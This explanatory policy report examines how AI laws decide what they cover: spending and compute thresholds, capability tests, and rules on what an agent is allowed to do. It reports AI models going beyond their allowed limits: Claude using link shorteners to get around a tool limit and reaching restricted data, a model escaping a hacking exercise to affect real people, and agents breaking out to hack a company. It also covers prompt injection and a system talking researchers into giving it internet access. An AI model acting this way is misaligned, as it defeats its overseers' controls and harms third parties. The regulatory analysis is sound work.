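The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. The sponsors were still revising the bill on 19 November, when Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement that she had published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

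### The same companies under each trigger

Whether a law counts revenue or spending matters for companies that spend heavily before they have any sales. Hazel, an imaginary laboratory, has raised billions of dollars from investors and spends $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose models. It has trained one with 2 × 10^26 operations but has nothing to sell yet.

| Imaginary company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
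|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar: start-up with a hacking model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fir: phone maker that spends $1.2 billion a year; largest model 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hazel: no revenue; spends $1.5 billion a year; largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Alder: $4 billion in revenue and $2 billion in spending a year; largest model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Heavier duties | Middle tier |

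Hazel has no revenue, so it falls outside both the states' heavier tier and the FRONTIER Act's, despite the bill's emphasis on spending. Developers must produce model reports only when they release something, so Hazel could use a very powerful model internally for years without publishing anything about it. It would still have to report serious incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could also suspend the model in an emergency, but would have little routine information to act on. Removing the $50 million revenue condition would put Hazel in the middle tier and require it to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

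The laws exclude Fir because they combine their tests with "and." But adding a test with "and" can never bring in a dangerous company that the law already missed. To cover Cedar, a law would need to use "or," so that it applies to a developer that is large or whose model has a specified dangerous ability.

### A capability definition under federal control

Congress could add that second condition by asking a federal body to maintain a definition based on what models can do. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center could publish a list of abilities, such as breaking into a protected hospital network without human help, and the tests that show whether a model has them. It could revise both as models and tests improved, without waiting for a new law.

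The FRONTIER Act only partly ties coverage to risk. It requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But the Under Secretary may change only the amounts of compute, revenue and spending, and may only raise them. Raising them can release a company like Fir if it ever crosses the thresholds by accident, but it can't bring in Cedar, even if officials have watched its model break into a network.

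Ball and Ramakrishnan have doubts about capability triggers, but they concede in a note that it might be reasonable to impose some duties on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers word the trigger cautiously. If Congress added such a trigger to one based on spending, only smaller developers could escape the rule by not testing, because the spending trigger would still cover larger ones.

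For those smaller companies, the federal body would have to do some of the testing itself. It could download a model with open weights, or pay for access to one sold commercially. If Cedar kept its model private, officials would first have to know that Cedar existed, and would then need a tip from an insider or a legal power to demand access.

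## The case for rules about what a system is allowed to do

Cedar Probe, the start-up's hacking model, can't break into a hospital from a computer with no network connection. Because of cases like this, supporters of affordance triggers want a rule to apply when someone gives a system the means to do harm, whichever model it uses. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions the tools a model can use, but only as one factor the Commission considers when judging a model's capabilities.

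### Abilities and opportunities

The idea comes largely from Apollo Research, a London organization that evaluates AI models. In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, defined affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available. They use the concept to separate three senses of "capability":

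- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. A chatbot saved on a disconnected drive still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web can't do so without a connection.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining more affordances by itself. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with web access it could find a calculator.

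A new tool does not change a system's absolute capabilities, but it expands the other two kinds. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditing to increase with both absolute capabilities and affordances. They recommend auditing every proposed change in affordances, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. They also suggest making advanced agents ask a person's permission before they go online, spend money, run code or copy themselves.

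Their definition also counts how many people can use a system, so publishing a model's weights changes its affordances even if nobody adds a tool. They think affordances matter more than the usual distinction between training and deployment. A model that learns by acting on the live internet can do damage before its developer releases it.

### A coding assistant in four steps

Suppose a hospital's IT department buys a coding assistant built on Alder One. At first the assistant has only a chat window. A programmer pastes in code, reads the suggested fix and decides whether to use it. The hospital then gives the assistant more access in four steps, and a law based on what a system is allowed to do could add a new duty at each step.

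**File access.** The assistant can now read the whole folder of code for the hospital's appointment system, not just what the programmer pastes in. It may come across patient records that someone left in a test file. The law could require the hospital to record which folders the assistant can read and to keep patient data out of them.

A shell is a text window for giving a computer commands. The assistant can use it to run its own code and check that a fix works, but it could also delete months of work with one mistaken command. If the assistant gets a shell, the hospital could be required to confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't spread, and to test it there.

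With network access, the assistant can look up documentation and install software. It can also send the hospital's files to strangers or attack another hospital. Alder One had the skills to do both before it was connected. The law could require a list of approved addresses, a log of every connection, and an independent review before the hospital turns on network access.

The hospital gives the assistant the passwords for its live systems so that the assistant can install its own fixes. A mistake can now cancel real appointments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there. A rule could therefore require the hospital to give the assistant its own account, with narrow permissions that expire, and to have a named employee approve each change to a live system.

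Alder One's weights, training compute and test scores are the same at every step, so a compute or capability threshold would treat it the same with only a chat window as with the passwords. An affordance rule also relaxes when the risk falls, because the hospital can end the last duty by taking the passwords away.

The steps are not fully separate, however. An assistant with a shell might find a password in an old configuration file and use it before anyone had decided to grant the access it gives. The hospital should therefore judge each step by what the assistant could do, as well as by what it is permitted to do.

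### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting the damage. Until developers can reliably detect such attacks, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

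- It can process inputs from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing a hidden order to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. For instance, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or the user could check each draft before it goes out.

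An agent's properties can also change during a session. The hospital's assistant could research a bug on the open web without access to anything private, then lose its outside connection before it opens the hospital's systems. It might still have read a malicious instruction, but it would have no way to send private data out.

Meta offers the rule as a supplement to ordinary security measures. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading the warning. Meta also expects some useful agents not to fit the rule, such as those working in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

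### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance covers these other risks too. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for any organization that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The government launched it in January, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* mentions that France's data-protection authority has also published a note on agents.

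IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how much it decides for itself. For example, one software-engineering agent can browse the web and change files, but only with a person's approval at each step. Another can do the same and deploy its changes by itself. An organization can lower the risk by limiting either the action-space or the autonomy.

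IMDA's factors for judging an agent's risk include whether it can access sensitive data, whether it interacts with outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be undone. None of the factors is the underlying model's size or test scores. IMDA discusses one product by name, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls. But its advice is about permissions, such as keeping the assistant away from financial transactions, and it applies the same advice to similar agents.

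The two documents differ most at the last step when applied to the hospital's assistant. The table assumes that hospital staff wrote all the files the assistant reads.

| What the assistant has | Properties under Meta's rule | Supervision under Meta's rule? | IMDA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read files | Sensitive data | No | Give access only to the data the task needs |
| And a shell | Sensitive data; can change things | No | Run code in an isolated environment |
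| And network access | All three | Yes | Leave out broad web search if selected documentation is enough |
| And stored passwords | All three | Yes | Give the agent its own identity, and no more authority than its user has |

Meta's rule requires supervision once the assistant is online, whether or not it has the passwords. If the hospital gave it the passwords but kept out all untrusted material, the rule would let it work unsupervised. Meta describes an internal coding agent like this, which changes live systems but reads only material from approved authors. That is reasonable protection against prompt injection, but the assistant could still cancel appointments by mistake. IMDA recommends a person's approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, wherever the agent's instructions came from.

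### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic adopted an affordance rule for its own tests in October 2026. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

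The suspension applies to every model that Anthropic evaluates internally, so nobody has to decide which ones are dangerous enough to be covered. This fits the earlier incidents, which involved more than one model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests. Another incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

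That January incident was one of four in which Claude was connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As designed, these tests would have complied with a ban on live access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found no others as severe. An organization that relies on an affordance rule therefore has to check what its systems can actually reach, which may take far more work than writing the rule.

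Claude's use of link shorteners is a small example of a different problem, that of a system widening its own affordances. Sharkey and colleagues warned of a more extreme case, in which a very capable system whose only contact with the world was a terminal used by researchers might persuade them to connect it to the internet. Limits on affordances are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, and a company still needs capability tests to know how far to trust those limits.

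A ban on live access could also make tests less reliable, because a model may behave differently on the real web than on an offline copy. The suspension covers only evaluations, but Anthropic had also observed unintended actions in its everyday internal use of Claude.

### When almost every product runs code

Critics can object that an affordance trigger now covers nearly everything. A spreadsheet assistant may write and run a short program to add up a column, so a rule for any system that "can run code" would cover both it and an agent that controls a hospital's servers. Listing tools doesn't help much, because IMDA describes agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets them do anything a person could do on that machine.

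One reply is to base the trigger on what the system can affect. A rule for any system that can change live patient records without a person's approval would leave out the spreadsheet assistant, and would cover a computer-using agent only if the agent had access to those records. Meta's rule also excludes many products, because it requires supervision only when a system combines certain properties.

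Companies already sort agents' tasks this way. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes.

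This approach makes it less certain what the rule covers. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if its agent reset a password for an impostor, a second reset would not undo whatever the impostor had done in the meantime. A regulator would have to settle such questions in advance or leave them to the companies.

Auditing every change, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, could also be slow for a company that adds tools each week. The drugmaker MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, reduces the burden by sorting agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at the highest get a technical design review and, where appropriate, testing. A law could similarly require an outside audit only for a few serious changes, such as giving an agent passwords to live systems.

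### Duties on people who didn't build the model

Affordance rules mostly bind the deployer, the organization that puts a system to use. In the example, the deployer is the hospital, which did not train Alder One and can't inspect it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the developer and the deployer are usually different parties. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before directly regulating companies that adapt models.

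The best reply is that the deployer controls the fact that triggers the rule. Only the hospital knows which passwords it has handed over, and it can take them back. Many precautions also work without any knowledge of the model, because a blocked connection stays blocked whichever model is behind it. IMDA prefers such controls to written instructions telling an agent not to use a tool. MSD applies the same principle to agents in software it buys. By default, these agents may act only within their supplier's own products.

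But the hospital still can't judge how likely Alder One is to misuse a shell. IMDA advises deployers to demand information and activity logs from their suppliers. If they don't get them, it advises restricting the agent's access to sensitive data or considering another supplier. A large hospital group might have the bargaining power to insist, but a small clinic probably would not. An affordance rule would therefore work better if Alder also had to give its customers the relevant test results.

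Deployers who intend harm are a harder problem. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But they work only if the deployer cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill, and none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. For example, whoever attacked the South Korean banks in 2026 could decide for themselves what their hacking tool was allowed to do.

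Affordance rules also do little about dangerous advice. A system needs only a chat window to help a novice grow a virus, because the novice supplies the laboratory, the money and the physical work. A rule for that risk has to depend on the model's knowledge and who can use it. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore bar developers from publishing a model's weights unless they can show that doing so is safe.

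## Whether a rule still fits the next model version

A model's knowledge changes with each release, and releases come quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's training data. A hospital could have used three different models through the same chat window within six months. The threshold in California's SB 53, which was more than a year old by then, had not changed.

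### Names and successor clauses

Suppose a country has six rules, each with a different trigger, and all six cover Alder One at first. Alder might rename the model without changing it, or change the weights and keep the name. It might also replace Alder One with Alder Lite, a new model that took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train but is just as good at breaking into hospital networks.

| Trigger | Same weights, new name | New weights, same name | Replacement by Alder Lite |
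|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Alder One" | Lost, without a successor clause | Still covered | Lost, without a successor clause |
| The name "Alder" | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Still covered | Still covered | Lost |
| Ability to break into a hospital network | Still covered | Depends on a new test | Covered, if somebody tests it |
| Alder's spending | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
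| The assistant's access to live hospital systems | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |

Naming the vendor works well for new model versions, especially silent updates, because nobody has to notice that the weights have changed. Naming a product works badly unless the rule also covers successors. Of the two American provisions on DeepSeek, Section 1532, for the Pentagon, already covers any AI that DeepSeek develops, so the word "successor" adds little. Section 6604, for the intelligence agencies, names an application, so without "successor" an agency could have argued that DeepSeek's next app was a different product.

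Neither section defines "successor", which could mean a model descended from the old one or a model that replaces it. A medical model that Alder builds from Alder One's weights descends from it, but doesn't replace it if Alder keeps selling both. Another company's model might replace Alder One in most customers' products without sharing any of its weights. Drafters should define the term by descent if they are worried about something hidden in the weights, and by replacement if they are worried about where an app sends its data.

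A successor clause doesn't help when the reason for naming a vendor no longer applies. If Elm, the imaginary foreign vendor, moved its users' data to domestic servers and came under domestic ownership, a ban on Elm would continue until an official lifted it. The No Adversarial AI Act would address this through regular updates and a removal procedure.

### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

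Alder Lite escapes the compute threshold because Alder found a cheaper way to train it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens across the industry. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of general capability. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's score to its training compute:

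C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the capability score, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year.

If b rises by 0.297, a developer can reach the same score with a lower ln(F). The reduction is 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would therefore take

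10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

a year later. It would drop below 10^25 after ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. On this estimate, by the end of 2026 a developer could match a model that had just reached the law's threshold with about a tenth of the compute.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of k.

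| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Cost after one year of a 10^26 capability | Time until it costs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the full range | 10^26 | Never |
| 4 times | Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| 6 times | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 50 times | Top of the full range | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

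Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to test this. They left out distilled models, so their estimate is little help in judging how cheaply a small company could copy a leading model's abilities from its outputs.

The rate may also have changed since. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models had been improving at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Broader measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心, so it would be wrong to multiply the sixfold figure by seven.

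Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, and regulators' rules for counting compute often omit some of what these methods use.

### Anthropic's smaller training runs

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. It also warned that more efficient training could keep risky models below the threshold.

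On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote that people often overestimate the company's training compute, according to 机器之心. He also clarified that the figures include post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

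Anthropic did not say which models were below the threshold. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that the larger Mythos and Fable models were probably above it.

If that guess is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company but not most of its models. One model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition doesn't remove that status when its later models are smaller. Anthropic would therefore still have to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers.

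However, the framework has to cover only frontier models, as do the reports that a company must publish when it releases a model. Anthropic could release the most capable model in the world without having to publish a report on it under California law, as long as training it took 9 × 10^25 operations. Several of the incidents that companies must report, such as a loss of control, also count only if they involve a frontier model. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway, but the public would then be relying on the company's policy rather than the law.

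A model can also come under the law after its release, because the count includes the original training run and the developer's later changes. Suppose that Alder trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each taking another 1.5 × 10^25. The first two updates bring the total to 9 × 10^25. The third brings it to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, even if that update only improved the meeting notes it produces.

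A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. But Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for making training data. A developer with modest training runs can therefore have an enormous total budget, which is good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a law should look at spending.

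Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, which would bring many more of its own models under the law. Because the revenue test would still exempt small companies, the cost of covering some harmless models would fall on businesses that can afford it. But if compute is the only thing that changes, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress at the central rate.

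Regulators might also have learned about this problem sooner. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but the law does not require developers to include training compute in their model reports. Kaplan published the information voluntarily, in a debate with OpenAI over how to slow AI development.

### More models above the EU's threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover more models over time, because cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run that only a few could pay for in 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Epoch's totals are probably too low, because developers publish less about models far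 behind the best.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Ball presents this as a dilemma. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the largest companies, smaller ones will soon reach the same abilities with less compute and escape the rule. If regulators don't raise it, the rule will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball adds that a bank generally wants to grow past the sizes at which regulation tightens, whereas compute is a cost that AI developers would try to cut even if no law mentioned it.

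Whether an update should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the rule's purpose. Helping a novice grow a dangerous virus does not become safer because newer models can do more, so a threshold meant to prevent it would have to fall as models needed less compute to gain that ability. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell sixfold each year would reach about 8 × 10^22 after four years. That is below the 10^23 at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the rule would cover a huge number of harmless models. Compute can't identify a fixed danger for very long, and a regulator would have to turn to tests.

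A rule meant to find models with new and unfamiliar abilities needs to keep pace with the most advanced models. The EU's stricter tier has this purpose, since its legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones. Kumar and Manning also considered an automatically moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

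A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a developer planning a training run would have to guess the size of its rivals' next runs. Kaplan's disclosure also raises the possibility that one company trains an unusually large model and another matches it with a twentieth of the compute, in which case the threshold would leave out the second model.

### Updates and modified models

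The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under them, Alder's monthly updates to Alder One would not create new models, but Alder would have to keep its documentation and compute count up to date. California instead relies on each large developer's own account of which changes are substantial. The European approach avoids arguments about version numbers, but after two years of updates a model may have little in common with the one the provider first assessed.

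The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies the model: that company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. Alder One took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a software firm that adapts it can use up to 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the stricter tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A firm that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its modification and doesn't have to document all of Alder's work.

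A threshold of one-third of the original model's compute makes it much clearer than the American definitions do whether the rules bind companies like Airbnb, which fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen models. Airbnb would become a provider only if it used at least a third as much compute as Alibaba did. A proportional threshold also stays relevant longer than a fixed number because it rises as the models people adapt grow.

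But the one-third rule measures how much compute went into a change, not what the change did. Suppose Cedar started with an open-weight model trained with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and used another 10^22 to teach it to hack. The modification took less than 3 percent of the original compute, but it created the ability that makes Cedar Probe dangerous. Better fine-tuning methods will widen this gap between compute and effect, because each operation will change the model's behavior more.

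California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* took a third approach. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold that a state agency could set. The dollar amount would have risen each year with inflation. Since computing has been getting cheaper while most prices rise, developers could have done more fine-tuning each year without the bill covering the new version.

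### Who changes the threshold

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act. Heim and Koessler recommended updating such thresholds regularly and using other measures to supplement compute.

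The Commission has been slow to use the power. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

The same note listed the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority, though it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting them in 2026. Those criteria are the Commission's main way of covering a dangerous model below the 10^25 threshold. Raising the threshold would help companies like Birch, whose video generator is harmless, but would do nothing about Alder Lite.

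California's first yearly review is due in 2027. If the Legislature acted on it that year, the new law would normally take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after SB 53 was enacted. At the central rate, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen more than 50-fold in that time. The Legislature could shorten the delay by letting the Department of Technology change the threshold within limits.

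The FRONTIER Act allows thresholds to be raised but not lowered. Raising them would fix the problem of covering too many harmless models, but the efficiency gains that Kaplan describes would call for lowering them.

State officials in California now want to do more than adjust a threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a November 2026 report that recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development. A duty on every company has no threshold to go out of date, but it would have to be light enough for a three-person start-up. Otherwise, the state would need a new way to decide which companies must do more.

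AI companies can change their own frameworks fastest, since SB 53 requires only that a large developer publish and justify a material change. This suits a fast-moving technology, but it lets the company decide whether a new model needs a new threshold or more safeguards. A government agency that can amend a published numerical threshold is slower but has less reason to favor a particular model. The agency could keep the rule predictable by applying each new threshold only to training runs that start after it is announced.

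### Which parts of a description age

A rule covering models that can break into hospital networks still fits when Alder releases a new model, but the test for that ability can become obsolete. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent, the test can no longer show which is more dangerous. A statute should therefore describe the ability and let an agency choose the test.

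An agency could replace old tests and keep its threshold at the same level by using a combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built. They estimate the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model, so a score on a new, harder benchmark can be compared with scores on an old one. The method works only if enough models have been tested on both benchmarks. A single score for general ability can also hide how good a model is at a particular skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted. A rule about hacking would therefore need a scale built from hacking tests.

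The world outside the model changes as well. If hospitals use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, a model that could break into a typical hospital's network in 2026 may fail to do so in 2028. An agency that kept using the 2026 test network would then overestimate the danger. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids part of this problem, but it will get harder to measure what a novice could do with only the tools of 2021, as fewer people will have learned to work without AI.

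Descriptions of harm can miss new events too. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The gap was in the duty to report, so a broader definition of the trigger would not have helped.

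A change of model has the least effect on rules about what a system is allowed to do. A list of tools goes out of date quickly, but a trigger based on what the system can affect, such as live patient records, should last longer because its meaning doesn't depend on which tools the next assistant uses.

When the hospital replaces Alder One with Alder Two, the new model gets the old one's passwords and sandbox. The rule still applies, but the hospital chose that sandbox after testing a weaker model, and Alder Two may be able to escape it. An affordance rule should therefore treat a new model as a change to the system and require the hospital to repeat its tests before giving the new model the old one's access.

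## How each kind of rule is avoided

Alder Lite fell below the compute threshold because Alder had found a cheaper way to train models, but Alder could also have stayed below it on purpose. Stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP because the EU's stricter tier starts at 10^25 would be lawful avoidance, while using 2 × 10^25 and reporting 9 × 10^24 would be evasion. An outsider may not be able to tell either one from ordinary engineering, since using less compute also saves money. Most documented cases of deliberate avoidance come from export controls, where companies have had years to adapt to lists of names and technical limits. Most of the ways to avoid the newer AI laws are still predictions.

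### Open weights under another brand

The easiest way around a ban on a named model is to use the same weights under a different name. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone modify and sell it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, which answers questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. A search for products called DeepSeek would have missed it. But Perplexity was open about where the model came from, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid a ban.

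Companies have since done the same with other Chinese models. Harvey, a San Francisco legal AI company, built its first in-house model, Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Google Cloud added support for K3 within days of White House officials accusing Moonshot of copying American technology (*Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House*, IBTimes UK, 2026). No federal ban names Moonshot, so neither company was avoiding one. If Congress passed such a ban, a government lawyer using Tenet would need to know which model it was built on.

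Renaming a model costs almost nothing, but running one as large as Moonshot's K3 takes a lot of hardware. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A cloud company can spread the cost of that hardware over many customers.

The DHS order on DeepSeek already extends to other companies' products that use its models. A government could enforce such a clause by requiring suppliers to declare every model theirs is derived from, with penalties for false declarations. A supplier that hid its use of DeepSeek's weights would then be deceiving its customer instead of exploiting a gap in the wording. No well-documented case of such concealment has emerged, though it would be hard to detect.

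### Affiliates of listed companies

A company on a government list can also act through another company. The US Commerce Department has dealt with this problem for years on its Entity List, which includes the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Officials can add a foreign company if they have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that its activities threaten American national security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a license to send that company goods covered by US export controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the list, generally presumes that it will refuse the license.

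For most of the list's history, the restrictions applied to a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not to subsidiaries that were separate legal entities, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to list each subsidiary by name. For example, it listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) says that this approach could let listed companies create new foreign firms to get around the restrictions, and that the bureau had often needed further rules to catch up.

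The bureau therefore adopted a 50 percent rule at the end of September 2025. Any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms, automatically comes under the same restrictions. The rule adds the listed owners' shares together, so they can't avoid it by dividing a company among themselves so that each holds less than half.

| Foreign company that wants to buy American chips | Separate-entity test (in force now) | 50 percent rule (suspended) |
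|---|---|---|
| Branch of a listed company in the same country | Covered | Covered |
| Subsidiary that a listed company owns by 60 percent | Not covered unless listed itself | Covered |
| Firm that two listed companies own by 30 and 25 percent | Not covered unless listed itself | Covered |
| Firm that a listed company owns by 49 percent, with some of the same directors | Not covered unless listed itself | Not covered automatically, but the exporter must investigate |

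To escape the 50 percent rule, a listed company would have to reduce its stake in a firm to 49 percent, giving up profits and perhaps control. It might keep control informally, for instance through shared directors. The bureau responded by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign and keeping its power to list such a firm individually. It also asked the public whether the ownership threshold should be lower.

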